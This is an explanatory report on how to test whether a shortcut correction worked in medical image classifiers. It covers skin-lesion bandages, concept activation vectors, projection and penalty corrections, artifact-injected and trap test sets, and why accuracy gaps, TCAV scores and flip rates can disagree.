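# Testing whether a concept-level shortcut correction worked

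## What a shortcut correction claims, and what a test has to show

A classifier is a program that fits a rule to labelled examples and applies it to new cases. Fitting favours any feature that predicts the label, and training data usually contain some that do so by accident. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, so a rule that relies on it fails when the correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. Image networks recognised cows by the grass around them and missed cows on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but poorly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital (by a metal token on the scan, for instance) and could predict pneumonia fairly well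 from each hospital's pneumonia rate alone.

A shortcut correction changes a model, or the data behind it, to stop the model from using such a feature. Engineers have many ways to do this, but finding out whether a correction worked is harder, partly because "it worked" can mean several things.

The standard example comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs on which many research groups train cancer classifiers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, retrieved 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images from the archive. A coloured elliptical patch lay beside the mole in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*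 (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed them next to healthy lesions. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them band-aids, while Nauta and colleagues identify them as colour calibration charts. This report uses "bandage" for simplicity. A network trained on the archive can learn to treat a bandage as evidence that the mole is harmless.

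The bandage is an artifact, the visible form that a shortcut takes. Rulers, timestamps and backgrounds are other examples. Core features, such as the shape of the lesion, are those that legitimately determine the label. Telling artifacts from core features takes knowledge of the task, because nothing in the archive marks the bandage as irrelevant, and bandages there are strongly associated with health.

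Ordinary testing cannot expose the problem, because the data are usually split at random into training and test sets, and the same bandages appear beside the same kind of mole in both. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to guessing once the shapes changed corners, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fitted the original pictures equally well, so no amount of testing on similar pictures could have shown which one the network was using.

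The skin classifier that Nauta and colleagues trained shows the same thing less clearly. It correctly classified 99.9% of the benign test images with a bandage but only 53.7% of those without one. The bandage explains only part of this gap. When they painted the bandages out, the network still classified 78.8% of the same images correctly, so the moles with bandages were probably easier to classify anyway.

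### Activations and the direction of a concept

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called its activations. For one image at one layer, the activations form a vector *a*, a point in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer. If we split the network at any layer, the part up to that layer turns the image into *a*, and the rest, called the head, turns *a* into a score *f*(*a*).

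Many correction methods assume that a concept such as "bandage" corresponds to a direction in that space. A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of this direction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. All the images should come from one class. If the images with bandages were all benign and the others mostly malignant, the vector would point towards a mixture of "bandage" and "benign", and removing it would also remove some of the information used for the diagnosis.

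A newer variant, the pattern CAV, does not use a classifier. It is the covariance between the activations and a label that is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, divided by the variance of that label. Delzer and Bender prefer it because the weights of a linear classifier respond to noise in the activations as well as to the concept.

With a CAV *v* in hand, one can ask how steeply the score rises when the activations move a little along it. This is the concept sensitivity, the gradient of *f* at *a* multiplied by *v*. (A common summary, the TCAV score, is the share of examples for which it is positive.)

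### Kinds of correction

The cheapest correction is projection, which edits the activations while the network runs and needs no retraining. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write it as

h(a) = a − v vᵀ (a − z)

where *v* is the artifact's direction, scaled to length one, and *z* is the mean activation of examples without the artifact. The product vᵀ(a − z) is a single number: how far this image lies from the typical bandage-free image, measured along the bandage direction. Multiplying by *v* turns the number back into a vector, and subtracting that vector moves the image back by exactly that distance. Afterwards every image has the same coordinate along *v*, so the head has nothing left there to tell them apart by.

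This works under two assumptions, which Bareeva and colleagues state and then doubt. Adding the artifact to an image must raise its activations along *v*, and every other concept must lie at right angles to *v*. Suppose the second assumption fails. Let *v* be (1, 0) and let "irregular border", a core feature, point along (0.6, 0.8). An image that lies 2 units from *z* in the direction of "irregular border" sits at (1.2, 1.6) relative to *z*. Projection moves it to (0, 1.6), and its reading for irregular border drops from 2 to 1.28. The model loses 36% of this evidence about the lesion even if there was never a bandage beside it, since projection treats every image alike. When there are several classes, removing an artifact that affects one class can also remove a feature that another class needs. Bareeva and colleagues mention classifiers that recognise horses by the hurdles in the picture.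 Hurdles resemble stripes inside the network, and the network needs stripes to recognise zebras.

Another approach retrains the network, or the layers after the cut, on the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the squared concept sensitivity, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This flattens the score along *v*. But sensitivity is the score's slope at a single point, and a real bandage moves the activations a finite distance, so a score that is flat around the training images can still drop farther away. Rieger and colleagues use no CAV. They instead locate the bandage in each picture and penalise the importance that an explanation method assigns to that region.

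Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that a biased network has usually learned the core features but gives them too little weight. It refits only the final layer, using a small data set in which every combination of label and artifact is equally common. The earlier layers don't change, so they still encode the artifact, such as a bandage. The rarest combination limits the size of the data set, and Delzer and Bender point out that with few such cases the retraining may not help.

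The remaining option is to repair the training data. Nauta and colleagues trained an inpainting model, which fills holes in pictures with plausible pixels, to replace every bandage in the training images with skin, and then retrained the classifier. Counterfactual knowledge distillation also changes the training data. An algorithm alters each training image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher (a human expert, or in experiments an unbiased model) checks whether the right answer really changed. If it did not, the algorithm has altered a shortcut, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, which used small data sets with strong correlations, this method improved generalisation most consistently. They add that validation sets under these conditions contain too few of the rare cases to choose between methods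 or tune one reliably.

### Reliance

Reliance is how much a model's output changes when only the artifact changes. It is a counterfactual quantity. For example, measuring reliance on bandages means comparing the model's outputs for two photographs of the same mole, one with a bandage and one without, but an archive normally holds only one of them.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a strict definition of invariance to an artifact. Let X(s) be the input that would have arisen had the artifact taken the value s, all else being equal. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for every pair of values, except perhaps on cases of probability zero. Since nobody observes both inputs, the paper derives conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in observed data. When the label causes the features, as a disease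 causes the look of a lesion, the predictor's outputs must have the same distribution with and without the artifact among cases with the same label.

Every invariant predictor passes that check, but so do some predictors that are not invariant. Suppose a bandage raises the malignancy score of half the melanomas from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of the other half from 0.6 to 0.4. The scores of melanomas with and without bandages then have identical distributions, even though the bandage changes every score. Detecting this requires comparing the scores of the same melanoma with and without a bandage.

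Testers therefore make the missing image themselves. Nauta and colleagues cut bandages out of benign images, pasted them into 361 images of malignant lesions, and ran the images through the classifier with and without the bandages. The predicted probability of cancer changed by 0.46 on average, and the predicted class changed for 69.5% of the lesions. Painting the bandages out of benign images changed the predicted class for 21.1% of them. Reliance on a shortcut is usually measured by the average change in the output and the share of predictions that flip. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses the flip rate for X-ray classifiers that depend on the angle from which the scan was taken. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) measures a shortcut's strength by how much a language model's prediction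 shifts after the shortcut is edited.

Such a test is reliable only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the score. A pasted bandage might cover part of the lesion, and the score could fall for that reason instead. Nauta and colleagues discarded the images in which the bandage visibly covered the lesion. They also filled the same area with artificial skin instead of a bandage, and the large drops did not recur, so the bandage itself was responsible. Another problem arises if the same image generator produces both the corrected training data and the test images, because the model may pass only by having adapted to that generator's output. The chest X-ray work therefore tests the model with images from a second, independent generator.

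### What reliance costs

A model can rely on a shortcut and still be right most of the time, which raises the question of how much accuracy it loses by doing so. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives an exact answer for squared error. The result is general, although the paper's subject is far from medicine. It studies how to predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given mathematical problem from measured features of the problem.

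Split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label *y* that the core part lacks. During deployment it carries none. Let *h* be the predictor and let h̄ be the same predictor averaged over the spurious part, so that h̄ depends on the core part only. Then, with all averages (E) taken over deployment data,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

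The squared error at deployment equals the squared error of the averaged predictor h̄ plus the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes, if the spurious feature and the label are independent once the core part is fixed. Squaring h − y = (h − h̄) + (h̄ − y) gives these two terms and a cross term, 2(h − h̄)(h̄ − y). With the core part fixed, the first bracket varies only with the spurious feature and the second only with the label. Because the two are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is zero because h − h̄ averages to zero by construction.

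For example, say 30% of moles with a certain appearance are malignant, whether or not they have a bandage, and half have one. The network predicts 0.5 for those without a bandage and 0.1 for those with one, so the averaged predictor gives 0.3, and its mean squared error is 0.21. The variation due to the bandage adds 0.04, which brings the network's error to 0.25.

The condition is that at deployment the spurious feature carries no information about the label once the core feature is known. It has to hold exactly, and it can easily fail. If nurses at a clinic bandage only moles that a biopsy has already cleared, the bandage carries information that the photograph of the mole lacks, the cross term is negative, and a network that uses the bandage can beat one that ignores it. Tanaka and colleagues concede that their own shifting features partly break the condition, because these features also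 contain information that stays valid, and they apply the argument only to the part that loses its relation to the label. The argument is also limited because the formula compares a model with its own average, whereas a real correction produces a third model, which may have lost core information and do worse than either.

Their experiment also shows why accuracy on familiar data is a poor test of a correction. Some optimisation algorithms use only the order of the values they meet, so stretching those values without reordering them changes many of the measured features but not the algorithms' performance. A model that used all the features explained 85% of the variance on ordinary test problems and 23% on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect explained 45% on both. Testing only on ordinary problems would therefore have favoured the first model, even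 though it did worse on stretched ones.

### Five things "it worked" can mean

When someone reports that a correction worked, the report may amount to any of these claims:

1. The output no longer moves with the artifact. The test is to add or remove the artifact in otherwise identical inputs.
2. Accuracy holds where the correlation breaks, for instance on malignant moles with bandages. Testers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and artifact.
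3. The internal computation no longer uses the artifact. Evidence comes from sensitivity along the CAV and, with more care, from probes, small classifiers that try to read the artifact from the activations.
4. Legitimate performance survives, so that the correction has not taken core features away along with the artifact.
5. The result holds on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital's images.

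Even a very small model can keep its accuracy on a test set where the shortcut correlation is broken, have a flip rate of zero there, and still rely on the shortcut. Suppose a network scores a mole as c − 3b, where c measures how irregular the outline is and b is 1 if there is a bandage and 0 otherwise, and calls the mole malignant when the score exceeds 2. A correction changes the formula to c − 0.5b. The test set contains malignant moles with c = 4 and benign ones with c = 1, each with and without bandages. Before the correction, a malignant mole with a bandage scored 1 and the network missed it. Now it scores 3.5. The network classifies every group with 100% accuracy, its weight on c is unchanged, and adding or removing a bandage changes none of its predictions on the test set. But a bandage still lowers every score by half a point. When a second hospital sends in earlier cancers with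 c = 2.3, the network catches those without a bandage and misses those with one, which score 1.8.

The opposite failure, removing the shortcut along with useful evidence, is easier to produce. A network that answers "benign" to every picture doesn't rely on bandages, in its behavior or internally, but it is useless. The projection that removed 36% of the irregular lesion's evidence is a milder case of this failure.

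A model may also keep using an artifact internally even when its output shows no effect. Suppose that after a correction, a bandage affects the score by two routes, one lowering it by 3 and the other raising it by 3, and that the second route operates only for small moles. On a test set of small moles, the two effects cancel, so the model appears not to rely on the bandage. On a large mole, the bandage lowers the score by 3. The correction achieved only suppression, meaning that it removed the artifact's effect on the tested cases but left the reliance in place for others.

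Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier on images with the bandages painted out. Removing bandages from benign test images then changed 0.6% of its answers, down from 21.1% before retraining. Ordinary performance changed little. The share of cancers it caught went from 90.2% to 86.8%, and the share of bandage-free benign moles it correctly classified rose from 53.7% to 58.6%. These results alone would have made the correction look complete. But pasting bandages into malignant images still changed 33.5% of the answers, and the share of cancers caught on those images fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suspect that the retrained network's answers may have become unreliable because it had never seen bandages in training. Whatever the cause, the test showed that bandages could still make the classifier miss cancers, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

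A test set can also lack the cases needed to show whether a correction worked. Rieger and colleagues reported that their penalty improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cancers and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61 on images without bandages. That is decent evidence that the penalty preserved legitimate performance, but only weak evidence that the network relies less on bandages. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that the archive has benign moles with and without bandages, but no malignant moles with them. No score on its real images can therefore show how the network classifies a malignant mole with a bandage.

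A model's performance in a new setting needs a separate test, even if the model passes all the others. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor in a new setting, provided that the causal structure and the share of each label stay the same and only the accidental association between label and artifact changes. Some causal structures need further assumptions. These conditions seldom hold at a new hospital, where patients may be older or younger, cameras may differ, cancer may be more or less common, and images may contain artifacts that nobody has thought to remove.

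## Timestamps, microscope rings and brightness shifts added to medical images

Researchers can add an artifact to images when a data set lacks the cases needed to test a correction, as the ISIC archive lacks malignant moles with bandages. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) added artifacts to four public medical data sets, in each case to some of the examples of a single class. They trained networks on the altered data, corrected the networks, and tested them with the artifact in every class. Because a program had added the artifact, they knew which training examples had it and could add it to any other example in the same way.

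- ISIC2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. On 20% of the melanomas they drew a black circular frame like the one a microscope leaves around its field of view.
- HyperKvasir has 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, which they sorted into "disease" and "no disease". They put a timestamp on 10% of the training images with disease.
- CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, of which they used 28,878. They brightened 10% of the X-rays that showed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).
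- PTB-XL has 21,837 electrocardiograms, ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads. In half the recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle, they filled the first second of one lead with a constant high value.

The image experiments used VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), three standard networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

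### Building the test set

An artifact-injected test set takes four steps:

1. Set some images aside for testing.
2. Add the artifact to part of one class in the training images and train the network. A ring now predicts melanoma.
3. Make two copies of the test images. Leave one copy alone (the clean set) and add the artifact to every image in the other, whatever its class.
4. Run the network on both copies, before and after the correction.

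Adding a ring doesn't change the lesion, so the labels stay correct in both copies. Every image in the injected copy has a ring, so the ring carries no information there. A network that ignores rings should therefore be about equally accurate on both copies.

Testers have to add the artifact to images of every class. If only the melanomas had rings, the ring would point to the right answer, as it did in training, and a network that relied on it completely would do very well. Putting rings only on the other lesions would expose that network but hide the opposite fault. A network that was corrected too far may treat the ring as evidence against melanoma, and it would do very well on ringed harmless moles. When images of every class have rings, both kinds of dependence lower accuracy.

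Before any correction, the ResNet50 network trained on the data with ringed melanomas correctly classified 87% of the clean test images but 28% of those with an added ring. The ring raised the share of non-melanoma lesions that it classified as melanoma from 2% to 85%. The network relied heavily on the ring, although only one in five melanomas in its training data had one.

### The earlier experiments with poisoned test sets

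The design goes back to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), which first circulated in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2022. The title refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The paper calls a test set with the artifact in every image "poisoned".

Its simplest experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, the researchers coloured 20% of that digit's images, left all the others white, and trained a small network on them. Every network reached about 99% accuracy on test images coloured in the same pattern. When all the test images were coloured, some networks lost little accuracy, while others fell as low as 10%, the score of a network that gives the same answer every time. Ordinary testing barely revealed this problem, because the networks scored only about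 0.02 percentage points higher on the partly coloured test images than on purely white ones.

Anders and colleagues point out that a successful correction should slightly lower accuracy on the ordinary test, because the shortcut helps on that test. Simply damaging the network also lowers accuracy, so a drop does not by itself show that the correction worked.

The correction continued training with 20% of the images of *every* digit coloured, so that colour no longer distinguished the classes. Afterwards, all the networks did nearly as well on the fully coloured set as on the ordinary one. This is good evidence that they had stopped relying on that colour, but weaker evidence about anything else, because the same colouring procedure produced both the correction's training images and the test images.

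The researchers then tested artifacts they had found in ImageNet itself, such as a watermark in Chinese characters on many photographs of cartons and a watermark in the corner of some photographs of garbage trucks. They compared each corrected network with a control that had the same ten rounds of extra training on unmodified photographs. The control matters because extra training alone can change how a network responds to an artifact. With the Chinese characters on every validation image, the corrected network clearly beat the control. With the garbage-truck watermark, the two networks performed almost the same, since the watermark did little harm to either. A test set with an added artifact can show that a correction worked only if the uncorrected network fails on it.

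The jigsaw puzzle class gave the most dramatic result and is also the hardest to interpret. The researchers treated the interlocking pieces as an artifact and laid them over every validation image. The control's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network reached about 50%. But adding an artifact to test images is only a valid test if their labels remain correct, and the pieces are arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. If someone lays them over a photograph of a mountain bike, "mountain bike" may no longer be the right label, and in that case a low score doesn't show reliance on a shortcut.

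In a last variation, Anders and colleagues changed the network's activations instead of the images, mixing in the same concept activation vector (CAV) that the correction had used. The corrected networks beat the controls by a wide margin for all four artifacts. Anders and colleagues warn that this shows insensitivity to the CAV, and so to the artifact only as far as the CAV matches it. For one artifact, a coloured pattern on ocarinas (small wind instruments), heatmaps of which pixels mattered showed that the corrected network still used part of the pattern even though it had passed the test. Tests should therefore add the artifact to the image, so that they don't depend on the correction's own estimate of it.

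### What the 2025 corrections achieved

Pahde and colleagues compared four corrections against a network that was trained further without correction. The *input penalty* (RRR, for "right for the right reasons") retrains the network while penalising the gradient of its output with respect to the artifact's pixels, so it needs a mask that marks where the artifact is. The *concept penalty* (RR-ClArC) retrains the network while penalising its sensitivity along the CAV. *Projection* (P-ClArC) edits the activations of every image, while *conditional projection* (rP-ClArC) edits only those of images that meet a condition, such as the CAV detecting the artifact in them.

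Besides the two accuracies, they report two measures of what happens inside the network. One is the share of attribution that falls on the artifact. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method, passes the output score backwards through the layers, and each unit divides its portion among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The measure is the fraction of the score that ends up on pixels inside the artifact's mask. It does not apply to brightness shifts, which have no location. The other is the TCAV deviation, the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5 on images that contain the artifact. Both should be low after a correction.

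These are the results for ResNet50:

| Artifact | Correction | Clean accuracy | Injected accuracy | Attribution share | TCAV deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | None | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Ring | Input penalty | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Ring | Concept penalty | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Ring | Projection | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Ring | Conditional projection | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
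| Timestamp | None | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Timestamp | Input penalty | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Timestamp | Concept penalty | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Timestamp | Projection | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Timestamp | Conditional projection | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Brightness | None | 0.81 | 0.44 | – | 0.33 |
| Brightness | Concept penalty | 0.82 | 0.79 | – | 0.00 |
| Brightness | Projection | 0.72 | 0.76 | – | 0.30 |
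| Brightness | Conditional projection | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.30 |

The concept penalty did best. It brought accuracy on timestamped and brightened images to within three points of clean accuracy, and on ringed images to within ten. The input penalty did worse even with exact masks, and worse still with masks estimated from the CAV (0.43 to 0.44 on ringed images). Plain projection lowered clean accuracy in all three data sets. Conditional projection avoided that loss and did about as well as plain projection on injected images, as expected, because almost every image in an injected set should meet its condition.

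### Where the measures conflict

Conditional projection only partly corrects the shortcut on the ringed skin images. Accuracy on ringed images rises from 0.28 to 0.60, which is still 27 percentage points below the clean accuracy of 0.87. Clean accuracy is the same as without a correction, and the TCAV deviation falls from 0.17 to 0.07, so those two figures alone would suggest that the correction had worked with no loss of accuracy.

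Among the three artifacts, the TCAV deviation after conditional projection is lowest for the ring, where the accuracy gap is widest, and highest for brightness (0.30), where the gap is only five points. The uncorrected networks show a similar mismatch, since the ring reduced accuracy the most but had the smallest deviation.

The ring itself may account for some of the gap by hiding useful skin, but the network with the concept penalty classified 76% of the same ringed images correctly, so most of the necessary information must still be visible. Pahde and colleagues, who also saw low accuracy on ringed images after projection in VGG16, suggest that a network edited after training has no chance to learn other ways of classifying. This explanation doesn't fit the ResNet50 result very well either, because that network already classifies 87% of clean images correctly with no planted ring to go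 by. If the projection had fully erased the ring's effect, the network should have done nearly as well on ringed images.

More likely, the projection removed only part of the ring's effect. A CAV is one direction at one layer, and a ring may also move the activations in other directions. The TCAV score measures sensitivity only along the CAV, so it would miss any effect outside it. The score also depends only on whether moving towards "ring" raises or lowers the class score for each image, not on how much. A deviation of 0.07 from 0.5 means that the class score rises for 57% of ringed images and falls for the other 43%, or the reverse, however large or small the changes are.

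The vision transformer is a more extreme example. After the concept penalty, its average sensitivity along the CAV was 0.00 for all three artifacts, but its accuracy on injected images rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 with rings and from 0.25 to 0.31 with brightening, and stayed at 0.42 with timestamps. The input penalty left some sensitivity along the CAV but led to higher accuracy on injected images, with 0.59 for rings and 0.54 for timestamps. The concept penalty trains the network to have low sensitivity along the CAV, so low sensitivity afterwards shows that the training met its objective, but isn't independent evidence that the shortcut has gone.

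Attribution share has the same weakness. For the ring, the concept penalty and conditional projection both end at 0.42, although one network gets 76% of ringed images right and the other 60%. *Reveal to Revise*, an earlier study by the same group (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), shows that the share can stay high when a correction works well and fall sharply when it helps only a little. They planted the words "Clever Hans" in skin images of one class and retrained the last layer of several networks. In EfficientNet-B0, adding the artifact's direction to the activations of all classes during retraining raised accuracy on the poisoned set from 30.2% to 79.4%, while the attribution share rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. In VGG-16, the input penalty cut the share from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on the poisoned set only rose from 19.1% to 32.4%. They explain that the correction used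 in EfficientNet-B0 doesn't penalise use of the artifact and only encourages the network to find other strategies. In VGG-16, they think the artifact's signal was too strong for retraining one layer to overcome.

Injected accuracy can also be misleading. On the heart recordings, the uncorrected network's accuracy was 0.94 with the planted signal in every recording and 0.96 on clean recordings. Yet among patients without a thickened left ventricle, the signal raised the share wrongly diagnosed with one from zero to 43%. The reported accuracy appears to be an average over 23 yes-or-no answers, one for each condition in the data set, in which case a 43-point rise in errors on one condition lowers it by less than two points. Projection cut the false diagnoses to 2%, but accuracy increased only from 0.94 to 0.96. The TCAV deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.10 despite this improvement.

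### What a pasted artifact cannot show

The weak point of an injected test set is the artifact that the tester adds.

Planted artifacts are more uniform than natural ones, and they can be much stronger shortcuts. In their 2023 study, Pahde and colleagues tested the planted text alongside real bandages, which they cut out of archive images and pasted into test images. The uncorrected VGG-16's score fell from 80.1% to 71.5% with bandages and from 86.9% to 19.1% with the text. A correction that works on a crude, constant artifact may not work on a subtle, variable one, and vice versa. All the correction results in the 2025 paper concern planted artifacts, although it also reports that real rulers and bandages affected networks trained on the same skin images.

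The clean set may also contain artifacts. When Pahde and colleagues ranked the unaltered skin and digestive-tract images by how strongly the CAV responded to them, those near the top contained natural artifacts similar to the planted ones. Some "clean" skin images have dark circles from real microscopes. This makes the comparison between the two copies of the test set less clear, and it means some examples used to define "no ring" had a ring.

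Pahde and colleagues also warn that their pasted bandages may cover core features. With bandages on the test images, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.1%, and no correction raised it above 80.4%. These accuracies don't show whether every correction failed, or whether the network had hardly relied on bandages and the pasted ones were hiding parts of the lesions. A second test set with a patch of plain skin in place of each bandage, as in the check by Nauta and colleagues, could distinguish between these explanations. Brightening is harder to control for, because it changes every pixel and may wash out detail that a radiologist would need.

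Each injected set tests only one artifact, so testers can miss a shortcut they didn't think to inject. In the 2023 study, the researchers corrected VGG-16 for ink marks on the skin, then bandages, then rulers, and measured accuracy on a separate poisoned set for each. Accuracy on images with rulers was 68.7% at the start, 68.6% after the corrections for ink and bandages, and 71.8% after the correction for rulers.

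Some shortcuts depend on a property of the artifact, such as its size, and not just its presence. The same study includes networks that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. All hands appear at a similar size in the data set, so the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's relative size. Testing for this shortcut would require changing the letter's size while keeping the hand fixed, because pasting the same "L" into every X-ray would only test whether the network responds to the letter's presence.

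### Which numbers to report

Most papers compare accuracy on the clean and injected sets. The difference, called the accuracy gap, is easy to understand but can hide much of the artifact's effect, because predictions that the artifact changes from wrong to right cancel out those it changes from right to wrong. The matched-pair flip rate counts both kinds of change, since it is the share of images whose predicted class differs between the clean and injected copies.

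Let *b* be the share of images that the network gets right without the artifact and wrong with it, and *c* the share that it gets wrong without and right with it. When there are only two classes,

accuracy gap = b − c

flip rate = b + c

With more than two classes, the flip rate also includes images that the network gets wrong both times but with different answers. The flip rate is always at least as large as the gap.

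Two networks with the same accuracy gap can have very different flip rates. After the concept penalty, accuracy was 0.82 on clean X-rays and 0.79 on brightened ones. Suppose two networks both produce these figures on 100 X-rays. In network A, brightening turns three of the 82 correct answers into errors and changes nothing else, so the flip rate is 3%. In network B, brightening turns 21 correct answers into errors and all 18 errors into correct answers, so the flip rate is 39%. Only network A has almost stopped relying on brightness. Pahde and colleagues report no flip rates, and their two accuracies are compatible with either network or anything in between. For ringed skin images, the 27-point gap after conditional projection means that the ring changed the predicted class of at least 27% of the lesions.

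The direction of the changed predictions also matters. If most of them go from "normal" to "enlarged heart", the network still uses brightness as a sign of disease, whereas similar numbers in both directions may only mean that the brightening disturbs the image. This is a reason to report the false positive rate for the class that had the artifact in training, the measure that revealed the problem in the heart recordings.

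A flip rate still misses changes that are too small to alter a prediction, such as a ring that raises a lesion's probability of melanoma from 0.20 to 0.45. Anders and colleagues define a measure that includes such cases:

S = average of ‖f(h(x)) − f(x)‖ over images *x* without the artifact

Here *h* adds the artifact to an image, *f* is the network, and the bars give the size of the change in its output. A network that ignores the artifact has S = 0, provided that *h* changes nothing else that affects the output. They also define the reverse measure, which removes the artifact from images that contain it, but they expect adding to be easier. An opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath, so removing it requires guessing what was there.

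## Bandages, rulers and chest drains removed from medical images

Adding an artifact to a test image shows whether it can push a model towards a wrong answer, while removing the artifact shows whether the model can find the right answer without it. A model may pass one test and fail the other.

Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air that has leaked into the chest, with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain on an X-ray therefore predicts the disease. Suppose a classifier gives 2 points for a collapsed lung and 2 for a drain, and reports pneumothorax above 3 points. If testers add a drain to every X-ray, patients with pneumothorax score 4, patients without it score 2, and every answer is right. If testers erase the drains, patients with pneumothorax score 2 and the classifier misses them all. Their X-rays now look like those of untreated patients, whom doctors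 most need to find.

An ordinary test set would also expose this fault if it included enough diseased patients without the cue. When Pahde and colleagues planted artifacts, plenty of diseased examples still had none, but a natural artifact may occur with a disease much more often. Testers then have to search for the rare cases where the two don't occur together, or make them by editing images.

### Reversing the correlation in skin images

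*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) tested how well networks could still detect melanoma as information was gradually removed from photographs of moles. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.863 on intact images and still 0.711 when a black box covered the lesion and hid at least 70% of the picture, so the networks were getting a good deal of help from something other than the lesion.

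Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, tried to find out what the classifiers were using. They labeled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from a teaching atlas: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel on the skin, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches (the bandages in the earlier examples). Networks trained to detect these artifacts did well, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.98, but each artifact correlated only modestly with malignancy. The classifiers may have been combining many weak clues, or using something that nobody had annotated, such as a slight difference between cameras. Bissoto and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely, though both could be true.

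They then built "trap sets" by selecting training and test images from the annotated photographs so that the artifacts correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both, but in opposite directions. For example, if rulers tend to appear beside melanomas in the training images, they tend to appear beside harmless moles in the test images. A network that has learned "ruler means melanoma" therefore tends to misclassify the test images.

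The researchers tried two remedies. One replaced everything outside the lesion, in both training and test images, with the corresponding pixels of the average training image. The other was a published method called Learning Not to Learn, which attaches a small classifier for each of the seven artifacts to the middle of the network. Each classifier learns to detect its artifact, while the layers below receive the same training signal with its sign reversed, so those layers learn to make the artifact harder to detect.

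These are the AUCs on the trap test set and on two sets of images from the atlas, one taken through a dermatoscope (a skin microscope) and one of ordinary clinical photographs:

| Network | Remedy | Trap test | Atlas, dermatoscope | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Background replaced | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| ResNet152 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |
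| ResNet18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| ResNet18 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The uncorrected ResNet18 did worse than chance on the trap test, as expected if it relied on the artifacts. Learning Not to Learn raised it to chance level. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that such methods were not ready for skin images, and the results support this. They saw the most promise in the clinical photographs, where the corrected ResNet152 reached 0.701. But they compared it with a different network, an uncorrected Inception-v4, and the table has no uncorrected ResNet152. The corrected ResNet18 scored 0.024 higher than the uncorrected one on clinical photographs, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

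Replacing the background helped ResNet18 more on the trap test but lowered the AUC of both networks on the atlas. It also cannot remove hair, gel bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion. Using more training images, a different attachment point or deeper artifact classifiers did not improve the results.

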